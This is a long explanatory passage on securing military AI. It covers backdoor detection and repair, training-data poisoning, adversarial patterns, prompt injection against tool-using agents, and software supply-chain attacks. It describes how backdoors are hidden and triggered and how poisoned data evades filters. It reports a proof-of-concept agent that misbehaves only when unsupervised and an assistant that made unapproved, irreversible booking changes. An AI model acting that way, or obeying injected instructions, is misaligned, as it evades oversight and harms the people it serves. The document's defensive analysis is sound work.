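Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, however good the detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for two kinds of tester, under two different assumptions.

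An attacker can hide malicious behaviour in a model so that a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot find it. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. The attacker builds in a check for a valid signature in the fine detail of the input, such as tiny changes to the brightness of pixels. The model gives the answer the attacker wants when it finds a valid signature, and answers normally otherwise. Only the attacker has the secret key that makes signatures, so to find a triggering input the tester would have to forge one, which the assumption rules out. The method works for any kind of model, but someone who could read the model's structure might notice the signature check.

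The other result concerns a tester who has everything, including the weights and the training data. It holds only for certain simple models in which the developer draws some weights at random and then leaves them fixed. A dishonest developer draws these weights from a slightly altered distribution, and no feasible test can tell them from weights drawn honestly. For the main example, the random Fourier features method, the result also assumes that no computer can solve a certain problem about noisy equations in reasonable time, as cryptographers widely believe.

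Both results assume that the attacker trains the model or can rebuild it, so they are more relevant to dishonest suppliers than to poisoned websites. Neither shows that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in a large language model by posting text on the internet. They also leave open a defence that does not depend on detection, since an owner might spoil a hidden signature by adding random noise to every input. Reese and colleagues count the paper among the evidence that repairing models, a goal TrojAI took up in its later years, might be practical.

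### Searching a finished model

IARPA designed TrojAI for a buyer who has a finished model but cannot see how it was trained. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced sets of clean and trojaned models and tested the research teams' detectors on some that it kept secret. Over several years the teams settled on two main methods.

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's weights. A team starts with many models known to be clean or trojaned. It reduces the weights of each to a list of summary figures, such as the average, the extremes, and measures of the pattern within each layer. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the model does, so some teams sort the weights first to make the models comparable. The team then trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups and applies it to the suspect model. This is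 fast because nobody has to run the suspect model. It works best on small models for which there are plenty of reference examples, and much less well on large ones, where the traces become too faint. A model that is far bigger than its task requires also has spare weights in which a backdoor can hide.

*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the harm to its cause. For an image classifier, the detector picks one answer, say "empty road", and searches for a small patch that pushes many different pictures towards that answer, improving the patch step by step. It repeats the search for every other answer and compares the results. If a tiny patch is enough for one answer while the rest need large changes, somebody may have built in a shortcut. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew, although it takes a lot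 of computing.

The recovered patch may not look like any familiar object. In a related competition in 2024, researchers from the programme used image-generating AI to make recovered triggers easier to recognise, and organisers asked 100 people to pick the right trigger from eight options. About 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 3% recognised an apple, which is worse than guessing. An official might want clearer evidence before rejecting an expensive model.

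Detection is harder still for text than for images. A detector can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it cannot change a word gradually, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. For this reason, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis and call traditional detection obsolete for them. Their own experiments cannot prove claims that strong, because they list models of more than 7 billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI left for future research.

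### What the detection scores mean

TrojAI came to score its detectors mainly by *ROC-AUC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and the ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a trojaned model with a clean one, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

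ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models across all alarm thresholds. But a buyer has to choose one threshold, and cannot tell from a high ROC-AUC how many clean models the detector will wrongly flag at that threshold. This matters a great deal if trojans are rare.

Some of the programme's most impressive figures come from *linear probes*, but they are easy to misread. Researchers ran ordinary and triggered inputs through a trojaned language model and recorded its internal activity at each layer. They averaged the activity for each group and used the difference between the averages to define a direction. The further a new input's activity lies along that direction, the more suspicious the input is considered. Across the trojans in 40 of 209 available models, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

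These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used the best-scoring layer for each trojan. More importantly, the probes classify inputs and cannot determine whether a model has a trojan. The researchers needed labelled examples of triggered inputs to train each probe, so they already knew the trigger. A buyer who knew the trigger could reject the model without a detector, though a probe could help guard a model that the buyer had to keep using.

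The results also depended on where the malicious output appeared in the training text, which the attacker chooses. The probes averaged 0.998 when it came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

Most of the contests used backdoors that worked reliably. In the main language-model round, each trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams reached a perfect score of 1.0. Evaluators then ran these detectors on 12 models whose triggers all succeeded less often than that. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few to show that less reliable backdoors are generally harder to detect, and an earlier round suggests otherwise. In that round, models that answer questions about a text had much weaker backdoors than usual, but the median score fell by less than 0.05.

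If weak backdoors turn out to be harder to find, some attackers would benefit. A trigger that works one time in three is a poor way to hide a particular convoy, but it is good enough for putting security holes into software if thousands of programmers use the same model every day.

### Natural trojans and the problem of removal

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had attacked. A model that has seen cows mostly in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call these shortcuts natural trojans. They don't mean the supplier was dishonest, but the model may still be unsafe, because an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor. The difference between a natural trojan and a planted one matters most when a government has to decide whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage or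 ask for a better model.

Throwing away every suspect model would be expensive, so in its later years the programme also tried to repair them. It scored the repairs by a measure called fidelity, which rewards removing the trojan and penalises damage to the rest of the model:

Fidelity = (fall in the trigger's success rate ÷ success rate before repair) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before repair)

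If a trigger worked every time before the repair and 40% of the time afterwards, and the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, fidelity would be 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. A perfect repair would score 1. The best entry in Reese and colleagues' snapshot of the leaderboard for language models scored about 0.52. The teams tried retraining models, removing suspicious units, and training a fresh model to imitate the old one. Some of these methods greatly weakened trojans in simpler models, but the report concludes that complete removal is still unsolved, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

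### Newer scanners and audits

Work from 2025 and 2026 improves on some of TrojAI's results. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any of them affects the model's internal activity and output as a trigger would. Unlike a linear probe, it works without prior knowledge of the trigger. But it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it cannot examine a model that the supplier offers only as an online service.

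In an auditing exercise, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate the model that put chocolate in recipes, without telling them its hidden aim. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model and had neither the weights nor the training data, did not. Four teams are a small sample, but the result fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that questioning a model from outside is unlikely to uncover a backdoor. It also suggests that a government could learn more by negotiating for access to weights and training records than by writing more test questions.

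These newer methods justify softening TrojAI's conclusion somewhat for simple backdoors in models that a government can inspect. They give less reason to revise it for subtle backdoors, or for models that a government can use only through a supplier's website. Finding a trigger still does not show that a repair has removed it or that the model has no others.

### Keeping poison out of the training data

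If detection and removal are both unreliable, it makes sense to protect the data before training begins. *Provenance* is the record of where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source and date of every document, keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, log every change, and require more than one person to approve it. A developer should also take a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and check it before training.

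Fingerprints would stop one attack that researchers have shown to be practical. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses from which developers download the pictures. If an address expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures there. A check against the original fingerprint would reveal the swap.

A provenance record would not help with text that was malicious from the start. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text by editing articles just before the copies that developers download are made. The provenance record for an edited article would correctly show that it came from Wikipedia.

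Developers also use filters to remove suspicious documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000, which would still be only about 0.0003% of the training text in their example of a model with 5 trillion parameters. They take this as a sign that even excellent filters fail. But the filter also forces the attacker to plant a thousand times as many documents, which makes it more likely that someone will notice them.

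The calculation assumes that the poisoned documents are no better than average at getting past the filter, but a clever attacker would design them to evade it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as the filter failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another kind of attack, the model learns both the trigger and the malicious behaviour by generalising from examples that look harmless. Neither appears anywhere in the training data, so a filter that searches for bad text would find nothing.

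Provenance records may be more useful after an attack than before one. A developer who learns that a data source was poisoned can look up which models were trained on it, rather than having to suspect all of them. Records are also much more practical on a small scale. A defence ministry cannot check the trillions of words used to train a commercial chatbot, but it could account for every image or document it uses to fine-tune its own model. Careful records would probably help most at that stage, since a few hundred bad examples may be enough to poison the model. They would not protect against someone replacing the finished model with another, which calls for digital signatures on the model file.

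### Whether the attacker can use the backdoor

A backdoor is useless to the attacker until the model receives its trigger, and even then a human reviewer may reject the wrong output before it has any effect. This is why a backdoor usually lets an attacker corrupt a model's output but not take over the system.

Delivering the trigger is easy when the attacker controls the model's input. An army can paint a trigger pattern on its own trucks, and a hacker can put one into the traffic that an AI intrusion detector examines. Delivery is much harder when the model answers questions for cleared staff on a secret network, because the attacker would have to get a particular phrase into a document those staff give it, perhaps through a poisoned data feed.

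Some triggers, such as the date, don't require the attacker to send anything to the model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a coding model could also respond to signs that it was working on American government software. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which an AI agent looked for evidence of human supervision, such as a setting that required the user to confirm each step, and misbehaved only when it concluded that nobody was supervising it. The drawback for the attacker is that the more situations set off such a trigger, the more likely a tester is to set it off by accident.

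Human review is a better defence against false labels, which an analyst can reject, than against missing ones. If a backdoor makes the model ignore a convoy, the analyst would have to search the original video to discover the omission. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's outputs. This should help against a dishonest supplier or a corrupt employee, but less against poisoned web pages, which several developers may have copied.

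Even a perfect backdoor gives the attacker little control in most systems. The attacker has to choose the behaviour before training ends and usually cannot change it later, whereas someone with a stolen administrator's password can keep giving new orders. The risk is greater if the model writes software, because it can leave a security hole that, if reviewers miss it, lets the attacker break in later and give orders directly. The risk is also greater if the model is an agent with permission to send messages, change records or run commands, because it can act on its own wrong output before anyone reads it.

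## Misleading a sound model through its inputs

An attacker may be able to steer a system by manipulating its inputs, without ever touching its code or weights. A painted truck, a forged shipping record or a command hidden in an email can be enough. None of these requires a login to the system, and an investigator who later checks the software and the model file will find both intact.

### Patterns that fool an image recogniser

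An image model turns the brightness of thousands of pixels into a score for each possible label. Suppose, to simplify, that the score for "truck" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels. Specks of dirt raise some terms and lower others, so their effects mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can nudge every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, and 10,000 tiny reductions add up to a large one. Real models are more complicated, but a similar method works on them. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the score, adjusts the picture slightly, and repeats. The result is an *adversarial pattern*. To make one that still works when printed on an object, the attacker averages the calculation over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the pattern exploits weaknesses the model already has, so nobody needs to tamper with its training.

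One of the more realistic public tests used a stop sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Song, Eykholt and colleagues covered the sign with a printed poster that people would still recognise as a stop sign. In outdoor footage, the detector that the poster was designed to fool missed the sign in 72.5% of frames. A second detector, not used in designing the poster, missed it in 40.2%.

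The lower figure is probably the better guide to war, because an enemy would rarely have a copy of an army's model and would have to practise on a substitute. Even at the higher figure, the sign was still detected in more than a quarter of frames, so software that raises an alert after a few sightings might still report it. The detectors are also eight years old, and a road sign seen from nearby is much easier to disguise than a moving truck seen from a drone.

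DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to find out how such attacks would work in battle. In a description that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, DARPA noted that researchers had typically tested printed patches and similar attacks in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. SABER aims to build a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy, to attack military systems that use AI. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell how well these patterns work in mud, in smoke or at a distance.

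Much simpler tricks can also work. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts how engineers on a DARPA project spent six days teaching a robot to spot approaching Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres and two who hid under a cardboard box. The model had learned what walking people look like, which the Marines could guess without access to its weights. This is an anecdote about one early system, but an enemy with little mathematical expertise would have reason to try such tricks first.

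### False material in live data

A military controls its own satellites and radios, but it also buys commercial data and collects data from the internet. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that militaries combine these sources because decision-support systems are generally more effective with more data, but each added source gives an enemy another place to insert false information. Poisoning a live feed in this way leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike poisoning its training data. The effect can be immediate, and it should end once the owner finds and removes the false material.

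Plenty of false material is already circulating. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* describes Iranian efforts to spread AI-generated content about the war, with Russian and Chinese help. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda, and that Atlantic Council researchers found popular chatbots citing domains linked to it. This doesn't show that a targeting system would act on propaganda, but such a system may search the same internet as the chatbots.

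The best-known case of a false AI-assisted report may have involved no enemy. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller summary of what their sources told them. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the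 report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The ship's destination is also unclear. Homeland Security Newswire wrote that the supposed components were going to Iran, but according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not say where the ship was bound.

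Someone outside the government almost certainly could not tell this error from an attack. If an enemy had planted a forged shipping record and the chatbot had repeated it, the public would have seen the same false report, the same cancelled boarding and the same silence from the Pentagon. An outsider therefore has to judge by how common each kind of event is, which makes error the more likely explanation. Chatbots invent things without any help, none of CNN's sources is reported to have alleged an attack, and some of them said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

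Investigators with access to the chatbot's records could check whether any document it consulted linked the ship to nuclear parts. If none did, the chatbot made up the link. If one did, they could trace who published it and rerun the analyst's question without it. Even then, a clerk's mistake in a customs entry can look exactly like a forgery. And if nobody kept the records, the military may be no more able than the public to work out what happened.

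This ambiguity helps an attacker. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt its adversaries' AI. He writes mostly about training data, and describes poisoning by human agents as nearly impossible to attribute. He also warns that the United States is especially vulnerable to the same kind of attack because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. His article argues for a policy and does not show that any state has done this, but other governments can follow the same reasoning.

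### Instructions hidden in documents

A forged record misleads a model about the world. In *prompt injection*, an adversary hides instructions in the material the model reads, and the model follows them, which changes what it tries to do.

Older software can keep instructions and data apart. A programmer can specify that whatever a customer types into a certain box is a name, and the database will then never run it as a command. A language model has no such barrier, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the document as a single sequence of word fragments and generates a continuation. Markers show where each part begins, but they are part of the sequence too, and the model has only learned from examples to give some parts priority. This learned tendency is strong, but unusual wording can overcome it. Making a model ignore every instruction in a document would not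 help either, because an assistant asked to handle the requests in an inbox has to follow some of them.

The danger grows when the model is an agent with access to tools, because an outsider can trick it into using permissions that the outsider lacks. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, a name Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. His example was a program that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the program to save its output under the billing file's name, and the program overwrote the bills. Similarly, a stranger who emails a logistics officer cannot open the officer's files, but the officer's AI agent can. If hidden text in the email leads the agent to send those files to the stranger, the computer registers a valid request from an authorised account, and the stranger does not have to steal a password.

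### Measured success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 AI models. In each of 41 scenarios, the agent had a harmless task, and the participant could write text in one place that the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to use a fake marketing message to make the agent mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

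About 3% of roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the researchers think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

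The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability in a single exchange, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. But the rates also count every failed draft, including those by beginners, while a real attacker can practise in private and send only the version that works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has already found a working text may therefore have a chance of success closer to one in two than to one in 200. Practice is easier when governments use commercial models, since almost anyone can rent a similar one.

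An attacker who doesn't know which model a government uses can practise on the most resistant one available. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports much worse results for some models. In tests on legal work, injected text succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2, 58.1% against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for one smaller model was 30.9%, lower than for the GPT models, but this isn't a good reason to choose it, because it often overlooked the injected text. These tests used different tasks and attacks from the competition, so the higher figures don't show that models have become easier to hijack. Neither study tested a government system, and companies have since released newer models.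 Both studies found large differences between suppliers, and every model they tested failed some of the time.

### The same agent with and without the power to send

Suppose that an army headquarters uses an agent to summarise overnight reports and, to save time, also lets it send orders from the duty officer's account. An enemy posts a local news item about a closed road and hides in it an instruction to order the patrol at a certain bridge to withdraw. The agent collects the item with the other reports and sends the order. The patrol leaves because the order came from the duty officer's real account, and the summary that the officer reads in the morning mentions only the closed road.

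If the agent loses its permission to send orders and nothing else changes, the patrol stays at the bridge. The agent still reads the item with the hidden text, is just as easy to fool, and may make the same mistake, but it cannot send the false order.

The software around the model has to enforce the restriction. An instruction telling the agent never to send orders is only more text, and the injected text may override it. The agent must lack the login or tool needed to send orders.

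Some danger remains. The injected text could make the agent leave an approaching enemy column out of its summary, and the officer might then give a bad order without the enemy doing anything more. But the attacker can now only corrupt the agent's output, where previously they had partial control, and a person has to make a mistake before anyone moves.

A headquarters that insists on automated orders could divide the work between two agents. One would read the reports and pass on only a few fixed items, such as a map reference and a time. The other would draft the orders without seeing the reports. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what an agent does next. An instruction hidden in a report would then have no obvious way to reach the agent drafting the orders, although a false map reference still could.

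### Checking inputs and comparing sources

*Input validation* means testing material before the model uses it. It works best on data with a predictable form. For example, software can reject a report that puts a cargo ship 200 miles inland. It is much less reliable on ordinary prose, because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past systems with no previously reported successful attacks. Officials can also check where data came from, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised in 2025, though a trusted supplier may unknowingly pass on false information.

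Comparing independent sources can catch errors that no filter would notice. If a pattern hides a truck from a camera, a heat sensor may still detect the truck's warm engine. A drone can compare its satellite position with landmarks to detect false navigation signals. With documents, it is hard to know whether two sources are independent, because a hundred websites may all repeat the same fabricated claim. The chatbot in the ship case was wrong even though it drew on both public and secret intelligence.

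Outdated data can cause the same problem. According to Military Times, sources told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates for a strike on an Iranian school from old intelligence that did not show the school. Any number of analysts could have checked those coordinates against the same records without finding the error.

### Official advice on permissions

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one example, a phishing email causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malicious software. The technology news site TechInformed reports that the guidance also includes a confused-deputy scenario, and lists the NSA's five areas of concern: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected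 behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability. The agencies warn that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise much worse.

They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them continuously, and consider whether a simpler solution would do or the task could be dropped.

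This guidance is hard to reconcile with how quickly the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, is adopting agents. Many of the agents that staff have built on the Pentagon's chatbot portal may do nothing riskier than format memos, and the published total does not show how many can send messages or change records. But the agencies' guidance is not binding, and an organisation can decide for itself what counts as low-risk.

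Narrow permissions also help when there is no attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to a report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Without permission to change other people's bookings, it could not have removed that customer.

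Limited permissions make an agent less useful, so users keep asking for broader ones. Two permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and open web pages may be able to leak the files, because a request for a web page can carry information out.

### Approval by habit

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In the ship case, a human check prevented a boarding, but only after other people had accepted the report and aircraft had taken off. The report's standard format had given readers no obvious reason to doubt it.

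People tend to check a tool's output less as they get used to it. Defense One (2026) describes research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Military analysts may be under extra pressure to check less. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary of the CNN report, relays sources' concerns that analysts are pushed to produce intelligence faster because of AI, and that junior analysts, who are more used to these tools, may trust them without enough checking.

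Approving requests by habit can seem reasonable to the person doing it. If 499 of every 500 requests are sound, an officer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.8% of the time and saves hours of work, but an attacker needs only one bad request to get through. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, suggest that attackers could time a dangerous request for a busy period, or exploit systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. They compiled their list of threats with the help of AI and did not measure how often any of them occurs.

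The approval screen can make the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues describe a button labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a live database. An officer who sees only the agent's description of an action is relying on the part of the system that the attacker may have influenced. The screen should instead show the exact order and its recipients, taken directly from the software that sends it. Asking for approval less often would also help, so that each request gets more attention.

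Airports also keep screeners alert by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens and recording whether the screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly insert false orders into the approval queue, provided it was very sure it could stop any that officers approved.

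## How platforms keep malicious code from running

Painted trucks and hidden instructions work even on a computer that runs only the software its owner chose. The other way to satisfy the second premise of the takeover argument is to make the computer run malicious code. Defenders can try to prevent this when the computer starts, when someone installs new software, or when a running program tries to do something beyond its intended function.

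Suppose a surveillance drone has a flight computer that keeps it in the air and a mission computer that runs the camera, communicates with the ground station and passes route changes to the flight computer. A technician connects a laptop to install a camera software update that contains malicious code meant to fly the drone across a border. The attacker may have left the update unsigned or signed it with a key stolen from the supplier. Or the supplier may have signed it without knowing it was malicious, because the attacker had infected the computers the supplier uses to build its software.

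### Secure boot

*Code signing* attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who released the software and that it has not changed since. The supplier computes a short digital fingerprint of the software and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one. If an attacker changes even a single character of the software, the check fails.

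The drone needs a public key that an intruder cannot replace. The manufacturer therefore stores the key, or its fingerprint, in the processor's permanent memory, together with a short program that nobody can rewrite. This is the *root of trust*, the small piece of hardware or software that every later check relies on being correct.

In *secure boot*, each startup stage checks the next. When the drone powers on, the permanent program checks the signature on the boot loader, which starts the operating system. The boot loader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks the camera software. The order matters because a malicious kernel could approve anything that loaded after it. The unsigned update fails the kernel's check, so the camera software does not start, or the computer runs an older copy instead.

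Nothing checks the root of trust. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not repair those phones with an update. An air force with a similar flaw in its drones might have to replace the processors. Secure boot checks software only as it loads, so an attacker may still hijack a clean program while it is running by sending it a malformed image. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a careful designer adds a counter that stops the drone from going back to earlier versions.

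### Stolen keys and lists of permitted programs

A valid signature proves that someone used a company's key, but not who used it, so an update signed with a stolen key passes every check described so far. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of the worm with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, and Windows accepted the signatures.

Once the supplier discovers that its signing key has been stolen, the owner can revoke the key by telling every drone to refuse it. Revocation does not protect drones during the weeks before the discovery, and a drone that is out of contact may not receive the message. Many suppliers keep their signing keys in a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures but never releases the key. An intruder on the supplier's network cannot copy the key from this device, but might still be able to send it a malicious file to sign.

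A *list of permitted programs* adds a check that does not depend on the key. The computer blocks any program that is not on the list, even if its signature is valid. How much this helps depends on how the list identifies programs. If the list allows everything from a trusted supplier, the update signed with the stolen key still runs. The computer blocks the update if the list contains the exact fingerprint of each approved release and the owner has confirmed those fingerprints with the supplier by a separate route.

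A list of approved programs cannot prevent the misuse of the programs on it. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) cites a former FBI director's description of how Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid in American infrastructure, used tools already installed on its victims' networks. Administrators needed those tools, so they would have put them on any such list.

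### Authentic but harmful

The update from the infected build system is the hardest to block before installation because it is the supplier's genuine release. If the owner phones the supplier to check the fingerprint, the supplier will truthfully confirm it.

In March 2020, the American company SolarWinds began distributing a version of its network-management program, Orion, that it had unknowingly signed with malicious code inside. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into the system that turned Orion's source code, the text that programmers write, into a finished program. When that process began, their tool swapped in one altered source file, then restored the original afterwards, so the company's programmers saw nothing wrong in their own files. Up to 18,000 customers installed the program, but the White House later counted only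 nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to exploit. The campaign became public in December, after the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network.

Every signature on those updates was valid. The software was *authentic*, meaning that it came from the named supplier and nobody had changed it on the way. But a signature doesn't show that software is *harmless* when it runs. Anyone who relies on it for that is trusting the supplier to be careful and honest.

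Somebody using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems, without having to steal a key or infect a build system. Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 published two that contained the backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in what looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the downloadable package but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally read the source. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

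Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the compromised releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux. The discovery offers little reassurance because it depended on one engineer choosing to investigate a small delay.

AI systems contain many such components. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build and run AI. Together, these projects depended on 11,508 software packages, with about 392 million lines of code. In early 2026, attackers breached the build and release system of LiteLLM, a project that companies use to connect to AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys.

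### Thompson's compiler and the replies to it

Even if someone had time to read all that source code, they could miss a backdoor. Computers run the output of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code.

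Thompson's compiler added a secret password to the login program when it translated that program. When it translated a new copy of the compiler, it added the code for both of these changes to the copy. The attacker could then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source would have to use the existing compiler, which would put the code back. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code can never be enough to protect anyone who runs code produced by someone else.

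David A. Wheeler developed one defense in the 2000s, called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it bit for bit, because both follow the translation rules in that source code. The unrelated compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it does not contain the same trick.

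*Reproducible builds* extend the idea to other software. Developers set up their tools so that the same source code always produces an identical program, which lets an independent party rebuild the program and compare the two. This could have exposed the SolarWinds attack if somebody had rebuilt Orion from the original source on a clean machine, but customers could not do so because the source code was private. Rebuilding would not have been enough for XZ Utils, since anyone who rebuilt the program from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the package with the public repository would have been more useful.

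Another defense is to prove mathematically that the machine instructions match the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did this and so no longer had to trust the compiler.

All these methods still require trust in something, such as the unrelated compiler, the person who does the rebuilding or the program that checks the proof. But they make Thompson's attack much harder, because the attacker would have to corrupt several independent tools in matching ways. They don't protect against malicious instructions that an authorised programmer writes into the source code.

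### What a signature on a model file proves

Suppose the drone's update also contains a new vision model. A signature on the model file proves only that the file is the same one the developer signed. If someone poisoned the training data so that the model overlooks trucks with a yellow diamond, the backdoor is part of the file the developer signed, and the signature check won't detect it.

The owner can't check the model by rebuilding it, either. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the order in which graphics chips do calculations varies from run to run, and so do the rounding errors. These differences build up over millions of training steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure produce different weights. If an independent laboratory retrained the model and got a different file, that wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

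Cesarano and Monperrus instead propose verifying training separately from the other steps. Preparing the data, converting the file format and compressing the model can give the same result every time, so an outsider could repeat those steps and compare fingerprints of the results. Only training would need a signed record of the procedure, perhaps produced by secure hardware. This seems a sensible way to reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that such hardware does not yet work at the scale of the largest models. An attacker who controls the training computers may also be able to produce a valid record of a poisoned run.

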